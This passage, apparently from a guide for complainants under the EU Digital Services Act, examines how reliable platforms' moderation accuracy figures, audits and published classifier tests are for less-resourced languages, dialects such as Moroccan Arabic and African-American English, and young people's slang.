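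Facebook's much lower recall of 52% may come from a more demanding test. Its figures imply that fewer than one post in 100 was harmful, which is plausible for ordinary traffic. When harmful posts are that rare, Facebook can miss nearly half of them and still report an accuracy that rounds to 100%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its tools catch three harmful posts in 2,000. An unusual definition is a more likely explanation, especially as YouTube reported a recall of almost 100% for advertisements. Snapchat's precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 90%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported, so its three figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. They may be averages of separate results.

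A complainant should therefore not rely on these figures to argue that one platform is better than another. Comparing two languages on the same platform is safer, provided the platform used the same definition and a similar selection of posts for both. The complainant can ask the platform to confirm this and to say how many posts each figure is based on.

### Moderators and reversals by language

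Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the last before the template, covers January to June 2025 and allows a comparison across all 24 languages. It uses an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of posts removed by software that Meta later restored. For each language, the table shows this rate, the number of people reviewing posts for Facebook and Instagram, and the number of moderators with that primary working language at X. The X figures come from an edition of its *DSA Transparency Report* that covers an April-to-September period.

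| Language | Meta reviewers | Facebook automated removals later reversed | X moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% | 15 |
| German | 635 | 18.5% | 69 |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% | None listed |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% | None listed |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% | None listed |

X also listed one person with Polish as a secondary language, one with Irish, and nobody for Maltese. Its report represented the "possible rate of error" by the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country, counting decisions by both people and software, and gave no error rate by language.

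Maltese has the highest reversal figure of all 24 languages and one reviewer for two platforms. That person cannot cover every shift, and there is no second reviewer to check their decisions. Both figures are useful evidence under Article 34, because Meta would struggle to claim that it had no reason to examine its moderation of Maltese.

The figures for Irish point the other way. Meta listed no reviewers for Irish, yet its software's decisions in Irish were reversed less often than those in Spanish, which has over 3,000 reviewers. This is weak evidence that Facebook moderates Irish better, because few people may have challenged removals in Irish, or whoever handled the challenges may have missed the mistakes. Meta also did not publish the number of removals in each language, so a handful of posts could account for much of the difference between Irish and Maltese.

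Most automated removals also have little to do with understanding a language. In the EU, Facebook's software removed 19.3 million posts in those six months. Spam made up 56% of them, while hateful conduct, bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement together made up less than 4%. The Maltese figure may therefore mostly reflect mistakes about spam or nudity. A complainant would need a Maltese figure for hateful conduct alone to learn whether the software misclassifies insults, but Article 42(2) does not require one and Meta's report does not give one.

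Meta reported a combined overturn rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, lower than the Facebook figure for every individual language. The combined rate is misleading on its own because it counts all the "entities" that software acted on, probably including the enormous number of fake accounts it closes, while the language figures cover only ordinary posts.

Moderator counts need similar care. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta classed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. They also found that one person can count towards several languages. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no particular language and did not explain what they do. Meta had about 4,600 such reviewers worldwide for material like nudity, where language matters less. It also said it has reviewers for languages without official EU status but did not say how many, so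 a Moroccan Arabic speaker in Belgium cannot learn whether any of them work in that language.

Platforms published their next round of reports in August 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Drecksler (2026), an e-commerce newsletter writer, writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 41% fewer than in October 2024. Drecksler also reports that Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900 as it moved work to AI systems. These totals don't show which languages lost moderators. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no dedicated moderators for Maltese even before the cuts.

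### Why a reversal rate is weak evidence

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the largest published figure on moderation mistakes. Since the Act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed almost 50 million (30%). This is good evidence that wrongful restrictions are common and that appeals are worth making.

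It does not mean that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. People who think a removal was fair seldom appeal, so appealed decisions probably contain more mistakes than the rest. According to Meta's Facebook report, users complained about 2.25 million removed posts in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 786,034. That is 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the 23.8 million posts it removed. (Some complaints concerned earlier removals, so both percentages are approximate.)

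The 3.3% is no better as an error rate, because it counts every unappealed removal as correct. Suppose a platform removes 5,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 of the removals in each language are mistakes. In the first language, users appeal 400 of the mistakes, and reviewers restore 360 posts. In the second, the appeal form is available only in English, so users appeal 100, and reviewers who cannot read the posts restore 20. The platform would report that it reversed 7.2% of removals in the first language and 0.4% in the second. The second language's figure looks much better, even though its speakers had just as many posts wrongly removed and got far fewer back.

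A platform can reverse a moderation decision without admitting error. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", and calls its overturn rate only an approximate indicator.

Reversals of removals also do not measure how many harmful posts a platform leaves up. Facebook's report includes one relevant figure. People who had reported a post complained 1.94 million times about the decision to leave it up, and Facebook then removed 190,252 posts, about 10%. The figure omits abuse that nobody reported, or that someone reported without contesting the decision, and Meta did not break it down by language.

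The Commission's 30% also combines very different decisions. When users complained about removed posts, Facebook restored 94% of those removed under its cybersecurity rules, 55% of those removed for adult nudity and 12% of those removed for hateful conduct. Facebook users also made 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts, more than about removed posts, and got 23% of those accounts back. An average across all these decisions, platforms and languages cannot show that a particular community is worse off. A dialect speaker can cite it to rebut a claim that wrongful removals are rare, but needs other evidence to show that dialect speakers fare worse than others.

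### Where the reports and the database disagree

Researchers can check the reports against the Commission's public Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. When a platform restricts a post or account, it must send the database a short record with its reasons. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025.

Platforms do not have to report the language of the content they moderate, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out, so nobody can use the database to compare languages by counting, for example, how many Maltese posts a platform removed or how many of those removals involved software. The study also found that human moderation tends to be slower than automated moderation and is more often limited to particular territories, and it questioned whether platforms can handle languages with few resources.

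The Commission changed the database so that its categories match the template, and expected this to make consistency checks possible on a large scale. Trujillo and colleagues ran such checks and found big discrepancies. They counted the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, which should be the same in both places:

| Platform | In the report | In the database |
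|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |

The records on automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although it had supposedly made almost every decision on the day the post appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Anyone trying to isolate a classifier's mistakes therefore cannot rely on the automation label to identify its decisions. X scored among the best for its reports and worst for its database records. The researchers suspect that different teams inside each company produce the reports and the database records.

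*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that early concerns about transparency persisted a year after the database opened. The study analysed 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Several platforms had described special measures for the elections in their risk assessments, but the researchers found no meaningful change in moderation at the time. Either the platforms changed little or the database could not record what they did. A promise to improve moderation in a particular language would be even harder to check, since the records need not include the content's language.

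Platforms can revise their reports after publication. Snap published its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) on 27 February and released a second version on 1 April. Anyone who cites a figure in a complaint should keep a copy of the file and note its version.

### What Article 37 audits test

Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long said transparency reports serve as public relations, and examines how auditors might make them more reliable. Article 37 requires every very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance with the Act. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its response to the auditor's recommendations.

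Three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out most of the early audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

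Auditors have wide testing powers. The EU's audit rules, as Eurlexa reproduces them, define a test to include experiments and "checks of algorithmic systems". An auditor could run a sample of Maltese posts through a platform's classifier and have Maltese speakers judge the results. But auditors often work with benchmarks defined by the platform itself. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first round.

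Companies published that first round at the end of 2024, covering 19 very large platforms and search engines. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of its audit's conclusions were fully positive and none was adverse. Auditors did find some reporting faults. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* notes that Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended over illegal content.

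*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by BDO, another accountancy firm, shows most clearly how an auditor can reach a positive conclusion on language. It covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO gave X a positive conclusion on Article 42(2), the duty to publish figures on moderators and accuracy by language. BDO spoke to X's staff, inspected X's transparency report, and wrote that indicators of accuracy "were published for each official language of the Member States". It lists no step in which it recalculated a figure or tested a tool.

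This conclusion is doubtful even as a check that the figures exist. The X report in the table above gives error rates by country, and X's report on the six months after BDO's audit period gives accuracy figures for only seven of the 24 languages. BDO did not name the edition it inspected, so it may have seen a different one. A complainant should still open the platform's report and count the languages it gives figures for before relying on an auditor's conclusion.

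BDO also gave X a positive conclusion on Article 14(4), the duty to enforce its rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner. The audit defines that phrase as "Performed in accordance with X’s policies". On this definition, a company complies if it follows its own policies, even if they work badly for a community. BDO again spoke to staff and read X's published rules, and it lists no sample of actual decisions. The conclusion does not rebut a complaint that X's software misreads a dialect, because nothing BDO did could have detected the problem.

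For dialect speakers, the most important part of an audit covers Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including their linguistic aspects. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, issued negative opinions on both, according to the DSA Observatory, and X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO reached no conclusion on either duty. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X that covered both, and BDO said it could not obtain enough documentation about the reasons for those proceedings to design its tests. For that reason it labelled its overall opinion "Negative", adding that the result would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". The audit therefore does not show whether X neglected any language, or whether it assessed the risk at all.

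## Test results for dialects and less-resourced languages

Platforms do not publish figures for dialects, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers who test classifiers themselves. Most of these tests have found a performance gap. Recent ones found wide gaps for Moroccan Arabic and for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, and poor results for several African languages. Classifiers from 2019 performed poorly on African-American English, but results for English dialects are less clear with newer language models, and one test found little difference between standard and dialect text. Nearly all of this research used public models, so a platform can object that its own system is different.

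### African-American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on a public collection of about 25,000 tweets and another on a collection of about 100,000. Paid online workers had labelled both collections. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in language typical of white neighbourhoods. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

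However, the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher on tweets in African-American English (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%). Together with the 46.3%, this implies that the workers had labelled nearly nine in ten of the African-American English test tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged almost all of them usually matched the workers' labels. A company that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served the dialect's speakers better.

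The first classifier also let through a smaller share of the tweets that workers had labelled offensive or hateful, 1.1% in African-American English against 7.9% in the other group. On these figures, the dialect's speakers faced over-enforcement but not under-enforcement. But the figures depend on the workers' labels being correct, and those labels may be biased. Perspective, a public toxicity tool also trained on crowdsourced labels, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African-American English, a score of 95%.

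Sap and colleagues then ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive as tweets by white authors. In an earlier test, which sorted a different collection of tweets by dialect, the ratio was more than two. The smaller ratio is more relevant to a discrimination claim, which has to compare ethnic groups.

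The other well-known test from 2019, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. It applied them to samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African-American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. One classifier marked 4.9% of tweets from the first group and 1.9% from the second as hate speech. Another marked 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. Most gaps shrank when only tweets containing the same swear word were compared, and a few reversed, so differences in vocabulary explain part of the result. The main weakness is that nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse, so the percentages are flag rates, and some of the flags may have been correct.

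Some of these older tools remain in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, and found that it gave African-American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. A platform that still runs this model unchanged would have difficulty arguing that the problem is in the past.

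Tests of language models give more mixed results. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite each of 3,000 sentences from sites such as Twitter and Reddit in five dialects, then counted how often four models changed their classification of a sentence as hateful or not. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its classification for 20.0% of the African-American versions and 20.6% of the British ones. For the newer GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 8.5% and 10.5%. African-American English did no worse than British English on this measure, but harmless sentences were more likely to be reclassified as hateful in the African-American and Jamaican versions than in the others.

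The rewriting sometimes altered a sentence's meaning, so a change in the model's classification is not always a mistake. One British version changed a wish to shoot some children into a wish to give them a "good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the model no longer classed the sentence as hateful.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, came closest to finding no gap. They tested three small language models on 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. On average, accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on the standard variety by less than 2 percentage points for two of the models and by about 8 for the third. However, the models agreed with human judgements only about 49% of the time, so they mostly performed about equally poorly on all varieties. Software had also produced most of the dialect text from English originals, so the result is weak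 evidence about real posts.

Bias can also enter during a language model's training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score possible answers during training, matched human preferences about 4% less often on African-American English than on mainstream white English. This gives a company a reason to check how its finished model moderates the dialect, though it doesn't show that the model does so badly.

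None of these studies tested a 2026 general-purpose model on posts by real speakers of African-American English. The 46.3% figure is therefore poor evidence about a platform that has moved to such models, and the studies contain no current figure to replace it.

### Arabic dialects

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent dialect test. Native speakers wrote 24,051 prompts in five dialects and in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The prompts covered seven kinds of harm, including self-harm, fraud and hate speech. Annotators worked in regional teams, with two on each kind of harm, and colleagues checked their labels. Before the annotators discussed disagreements, their agreement on whether a prompt was safe was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

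The researchers used 70% of the prompts to train classifiers and kept 4,810 for the final test. The best classifier was MARBERTv2, a language model that had already been trained on about a billion Arabic tweets. In the table, F1 is the average of the scores for safe and unsafe prompts.

| Variety | Test prompts | Correct on safe or unsafe | F1 | Correct on kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 2,328 | 98% | 0.96 | 93% |
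| Egyptian | 438 | 99% | 0.96 | 95% |
| Syrian | 1,030 | 97% | 0.96 | 90% |
| Palestinian | 348 | 98% | 0.97 | 88% |
| Algerian | 193 | 96% | 0.95 | 81% |
| Moroccan | 469 | 87% | 0.85 | 81% |

Moroccan prompts made up a tenth of the test but about two-fifths of the errors. Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that the model's initial Arabic training text contained little from North Africa. A shortage of labelled examples does not explain the errors, because the collection has more Moroccan prompts than Algerian or Palestinian ones.

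Part of the difference may come from the test. All the safe prompts in Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian Arabic concerned adult content, and Algerian and Palestinian had no unsafe prompts on that subject. A classifier could therefore do well in those two dialects largely by recognising the topic. The safe Moroccan prompts concerned self-harm, violence and harassment, where safe and unsafe prompts are harder to tell apart. The safe prompts in Modern Standard Arabic covered the same three subjects, and the classifier still scored 0.96. Modern Standard Arabic is therefore the fairest comparison for Moroccan, which scored 11 points lower.

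MARBERTv2 missed 79 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones. These totals cover all six varieties, so it is unclear which error is more common in Moroccan. The test prompts also resemble questions to a chatbot more than social media posts. A much simpler classifier that relied on patterns of words and letters reached an F1 of 0.93, which suggests that many of the prompts contained obvious clues that real abuse often lacks.

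### Multilingual classifiers and mixed languages

Many recent tests concern guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is unsafe. They are mainly used to screen requests to chatbots, but a platform could also use one to moderate posts. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran three guard models, a keyword list and an ordinary toxicity classifier on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences.

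In each language, about 140 sentences expressed hate without slurs or swearing. At least 418 others were harmless but resembled hate, for instance because they quoted abuse to condemn it. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in five of the languages. The Hindi sentences were written in the Latin alphabet, like much informal Hindi online.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
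|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (Latin alphabet) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The false positive rates are high partly because the harmless sentences were meant to be confusing, and ordinary posts would probably produce far fewer false positives. The comparison between languages is more informative. Both models missed much more hate in Arabic and Hindi, although PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both. Both models also flagged the smallest share of harmless sentences in Hindi, so an auditor who measured only wrongful flags would conclude that Hindi speakers were treated best.

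These failures are avoidable. The ordinary toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful Hindi sentences, though it flagged 57.7% of the harmless sentences. In both Arabic and Hindi, native speakers who had labelled the same cases separated hate from harmless sentences far better than any of the five systems.

Sabadin and colleagues report that PolyGuard wrongly flags text most often in Arabic, and misses hate more often in Arabic than in any other tested language except Hindi. Their evidence for the missed hate is good, but their evidence for the wrongful flagging is weak. PolyGuard's highest and lowest false positive rates were 12.3 points apart, and their own calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference of about 12.6. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation software based on the approach they recommend. But they tested none of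 its products, and anyone can rerun the analysis on the public test sets.

Moderation accuracy is harder to assess for posts that mix languages because test sets rarely include them. Sabadin and colleagues consider the error rates largely unknown. They cite evidence that chatbots give unsafe answers more often when a question mixes languages than when it is in English, but that evidence doesn't measure moderation. A community whose members switch between, say, Tamil and English would have to do its own testing.

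*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose language models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Zulu. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models had an average F1 of 53.1% or lower across these languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss unsafe prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag safe ones. The leading commercial models from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made far fewer errors of both kinds.

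A language model first wrote the *AfriGuard* prompts in English. The researchers then machine-translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations, so the test has the same weaknesses as other translated test sets.

Performance on real posts may well be worse than any of these tests suggest. *HateDay* (2024) sampled 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries, and people labelled them for hate speech. Public classifiers did much worse on these tweets than on standard academic tests, especially in non-European languages. A platform that defends its classifier by citing a good score on an academic test is therefore offering weak evidence of how the classifier performs on its users' posts.

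### Evidence from working platforms

BSR's review of Meta is valuable because it used the company's own records. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended examining whether Meta applied its rules in Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, and analysed moderation cases from Israel and Palestine and enforcement decisions by both human reviewers and software.

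This gave BSR a much better basis than outsiders have for its finding that Meta over-enforced Arabic more than Hebrew per user. But the finding does not measure classifier error. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes BSR's view that the effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users resulted both from Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations and from mistakes. If Meta removed a post because it read counterterrorism law too broadly, even a classifier that was perfectly accurate in Palestinian Arabic would not have prevented the removal.

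By Lawfare's count, Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it was assessing six, and declined one. Meta (2022) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech since the violence of May 2021. It was still assessing whether it could send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect, which it began doing only in November 2024. In a complaint about a process duty, that delay of more than two years may be stronger evidence than an error rate, because Meta knew throughout of a likely cause of wrongful removals.

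The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, has studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, mainly through surveys and interviews with users, moderators and local experts. These can reveal failures that a classifier test would miss, such as posts sent to the wrong moderators, but not how often those failures happen or how they compare with errors in English.

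### Remedies that researchers have tested

A simple remedy is to tell labellers which dialect they are reading. Sap and colleagues tried this with 1,351 tweets, collecting five labels for each. Labellers who were not told the dialect said that 42.5% of the tweets in African-American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when labellers saw the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the labellers were white. The researchers did not train a new classifier on the improved labels, so the effect on moderation is unknown. Some labellers may also have excused tweets that were abusive.

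Adding a dialect tag such as "Moroccan" to each prompt helped much less. In tests by Zaghouani and colleagues, MARBERTv2's F1 for separating safe from unsafe prompts stayed at 0.95, and its score for identifying the kind of harm rose only from 0.89 to 0.90.

Training on more local data has produced the largest improvements. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents guard models built for Southeast Asia and compares them with ShieldGemma, Google's guard model. ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 64.6 in English and 41.5 in Burmese, a gap of 23.1 points. SEA-Guard-4B scored 79.6 and 77.0, a gap of 2.6 points, but it flagged many more harmless texts. Its false positive rate averaged 24.4% across eight languages, compared with 7.1% for ShieldGemma 9B. In Burmese, the rates were 22.3% and 4.6%.

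Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from a stricter threshold. The *SEA-Guard* tests include a second score that measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. On that score, the gap between English and Burmese fell from 7.9 points to 4.4. The new model does handle Burmese better, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the F1 figures. A platform that adopted it without adjusting the threshold could reduce under-enforcement for Burmese speakers while deleting several times as many of their harmless posts.

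*TWGuard* (2026) reports that further training on local, culturally specific examples raised an existing guard model's F1 score and reduced its false positives, so local training does not necessarily increase false positives.

Azime and colleagues further trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small general-purpose model, on their prompts paired with suitable answers and refusals. Its average F1 for classifying prompts in African languages as safe or unsafe rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Speakers of those languages would benefit from this even if the model improved just as much in English and the gap between them remained.

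Replacing a small model with a larger one can widen the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard ranked hate above harmless look-alikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the larger version, the average across nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and Hindi in the Latin alphabet stayed at 0.54. A company that upgrades its classifier and reports a better average may therefore have done almost nothing for the speakers who were worst off.

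In *AfriGuard*, the quality of a model's training in African languages mattered more than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a capable commercial model, still did about 15 points worse in African languages than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model that its developers had adapted to African languages, averaged an F1 of 90.6% in those languages. A smaller version did slightly better in African languages than in English, but its F1 in English was only 41.8%, so the lack of a gap did not mean that it performed well.

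Azime and colleagues also trained a small classifier, with 270 million parameters, that performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size on their test. Its performance on real posts is still unproven. Even so, a large platform would find it hard to argue that a better classifier for Hausa or Swahili is too expensive to try.

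## Test results for young people's slang

Researchers have tested moderation of youth speech less than moderation of dialects. The best-known study found that language models recognised less than half of the harm in children's slang, but it was small and the models it tested are now old. Newer models explain slang well when it appears in a sentence. None of the studies below measures how often a platform's own system misjudges slang compared with ordinary English.

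### The Generation Alpha study

Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha (people born between 2010 and 2024) from gaming, social media and video platforms. They asked 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models what the expressions meant, how their meaning changed with context, and what harm they could do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, from the highest harm score to the lowest.

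| Group or model | Basic meaning | Change with context | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

The moderators recognised harm about as poorly as the models did, so human review may do little to correct a classifier's mistakes with slang.

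The models recognised 66% to 76% of open insults, such as "NPC behavior", which compares someone to a background character in a game. They recognised only 38% to 49% of the harm hidden in friendly or neutral words, and 32% to 42% where an expression had become harmful over time.

The children's near-perfect scores partly reflect the study's design. The paper describes a sample balanced by age and gender, but according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta recruited 24 of her friends, who helped create the collection. The study scored answers against meanings that children had validated, and teenagers in another country or another school might have disagreed with some of those meanings. The children also saw screenshots of the platforms, while the models received only the phrase.

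The 100 expressions are not a random sample of what children write, so a score of 42% for harm doesn't mean that a model would miss 58% of harmful messages. 404 Media suggests that a parent might notice only a third of the bullying in a child's Instagram comments, but a parent reading real comments would also see the video, the replies and who wrote them. The harm test is even less informative about over-enforcement, because the models had to say what could be harmful about each phrase and did not have to clear harmless posts. Mehta and Giunchiglia report 23% higher false positive rates for expressions common among minority youth, but a test of phrases without context is a weak basis for that figure.

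Claude's overall score of 56.2% on context is hard to reconcile with its scores of between 62.3% and 71.2% in each of the three kinds of context that the study reports separately. The models are several generations old, and the researchers tested them as general-purpose assistants, without a platform's rules, thresholds or human review. For these reasons, the study is poor evidence of any platform's current error rate, but it reasonably supports the claim that platforms have had public warning of the problem since June 2025.

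### Newer models and real conversations

Even the older evidence was mixed. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, without special training, detected slang about as well as smaller models trained for the task. Ishita and Mamidi got worse results in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (2025) when they asked four systems to translate more than 100 slang terms into Hindi. A typical error was translating "GOAT" ("greatest of all time") as the animal. Such errors matter if a platform translates posts before classifying them. The study also notes that young people use "trauma" for minor inconveniences, which a classifier for depression content could take literally.

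The most relevant test of newer models concerns queer slang, which overlaps with youth slang in words such as "slay". For *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) collected 1,024 sentences from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary. They asked four models to define the slang terms and hand-checked the answers of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, with 50 answers per model in each of two conditions. Given only the term, Claude was right 70% of the time and Llama 64%. When the models were also given the sentence and told that the term was queer slang, Claude was right 100% of the time and Llama 90%, and Llama's other answers were partly right.

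These results suggest that the low scores for basic meaning in the Generation Alpha study would not hold for current models that can see the whole comment. But they do not show that current models moderate slang well. Dictionary examples are meant to make a word's meaning clear, while real comments often leave it unclear, and nobody tells a classifier which word is slang. The researchers also removed harmful and vulgar sentences, so they did not test whether the models could detect abuse.

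A platform could try giving its model a glossary. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) did this with Reddit posts, but the researchers still needed a separate cleaning step to remove false detections. Even a correct definition isn't enough to determine whether a post is harmful. *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand Chinese internet buzzwords, labels some words as harmful but warns against using those labels for moderation without context.

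*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and two colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a working system. The researchers recorded about 2 million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, after its filter had masked what it classified as unsafe. They divided the messages into 50-line conversations and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to find harm that the filter had missed. On 2,000 conversations labelled by people, the model caught 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers then read 440 of the conversations it had flagged with the highest confidence and confirmed that 322 were unsafe.

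Roblox's filter often masked explicit words but missed grooming or harassment that developed over several messages. Recognising more slang words would not fix that, because the harm lies in the sequence. The study gives no error rate for Roblox because the researchers could not see the masked text to judge how much of it was harmless.

It also shows how easily adults can misjudge youth speech. The researchers list "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm language, though they say such phrases need careful interpretation. Someone who writes this during a game may be laughing or losing the game.

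### Why slang is harder to audit than a dialect

Moroccan Arabic will be much the same in two years, so an auditor can reuse many of the same kinds of test sentence, but slang may not last that long. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a method for tracking how English words acquire hateful meanings, notes that most hate speech collections cover only one to four years. If a classifier's error rate on slang rises between two audits, the classifier may have got worse or the slang may have changed. An auditor can find out which by running the current classifier on both old and new posts. If it still does well on the old posts, the platform has probably failed to keep up with new slang. The time a platform takes to recognise a new expression may then be a better measure of its care than its error rate on a single day.

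The speakers change too, because a fifteen-year-old who takes part in an audit may be an adult before a regulator finishes investigating, and may no longer know what fifteen-year-olds are saying. "Young people" is therefore too broad a category for recruiting labellers. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* had 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21, but only five were under 16. Each of the 66 labelled 300 texts that adults had considered harmless, and together they found roughly one in six toxic. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to label a text toxic, so the result may not hold for thirteen-year-olds.

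Participants in that study were also more tolerant of remarks from friends than from strangers. Language models detected the hurtful texts better when they were given context, such as who had sent them, but they also began to exaggerate the risks. An auditor who tests only the words therefore leaves out context that affects whether a text should be judged hurtful.

Young people and other groups adopt each other's words. Denitto and Savoldi found that the models' definitions were least accurate for terms that queer communities share with other groups, such as speakers of African-American English. A model that appears to fail on teenagers' slang may therefore be failing on a dialect, which could support a race discrimination claim where an age discrimination claim is unavailable.

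An auditor should record the writer's age and the wording separately to distinguish the effect of age from the effect of slang. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts that contain slang and 2% of other harmless posts, whoever wrote them. If half of teenagers' harmless posts and a tenth of adults' contain slang, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of teenagers' harmless posts and 2.6% of adults'. An auditor who compared only the two age groups would find a gap of 2.4 percentage points and miss the 6-point gap between posts with slang and posts without it.

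Unusual spelling also complicates the test. Kaushik and Hasan found that some users respelled words or split them across messages after the filter had caught them. But playful respelling is also common in slang, so a classifier that treats every odd spelling as evasion will remove harmless jokes. The test set therefore needs both harmless and abusive respellings.

### Classifiers trained on young people's conversations

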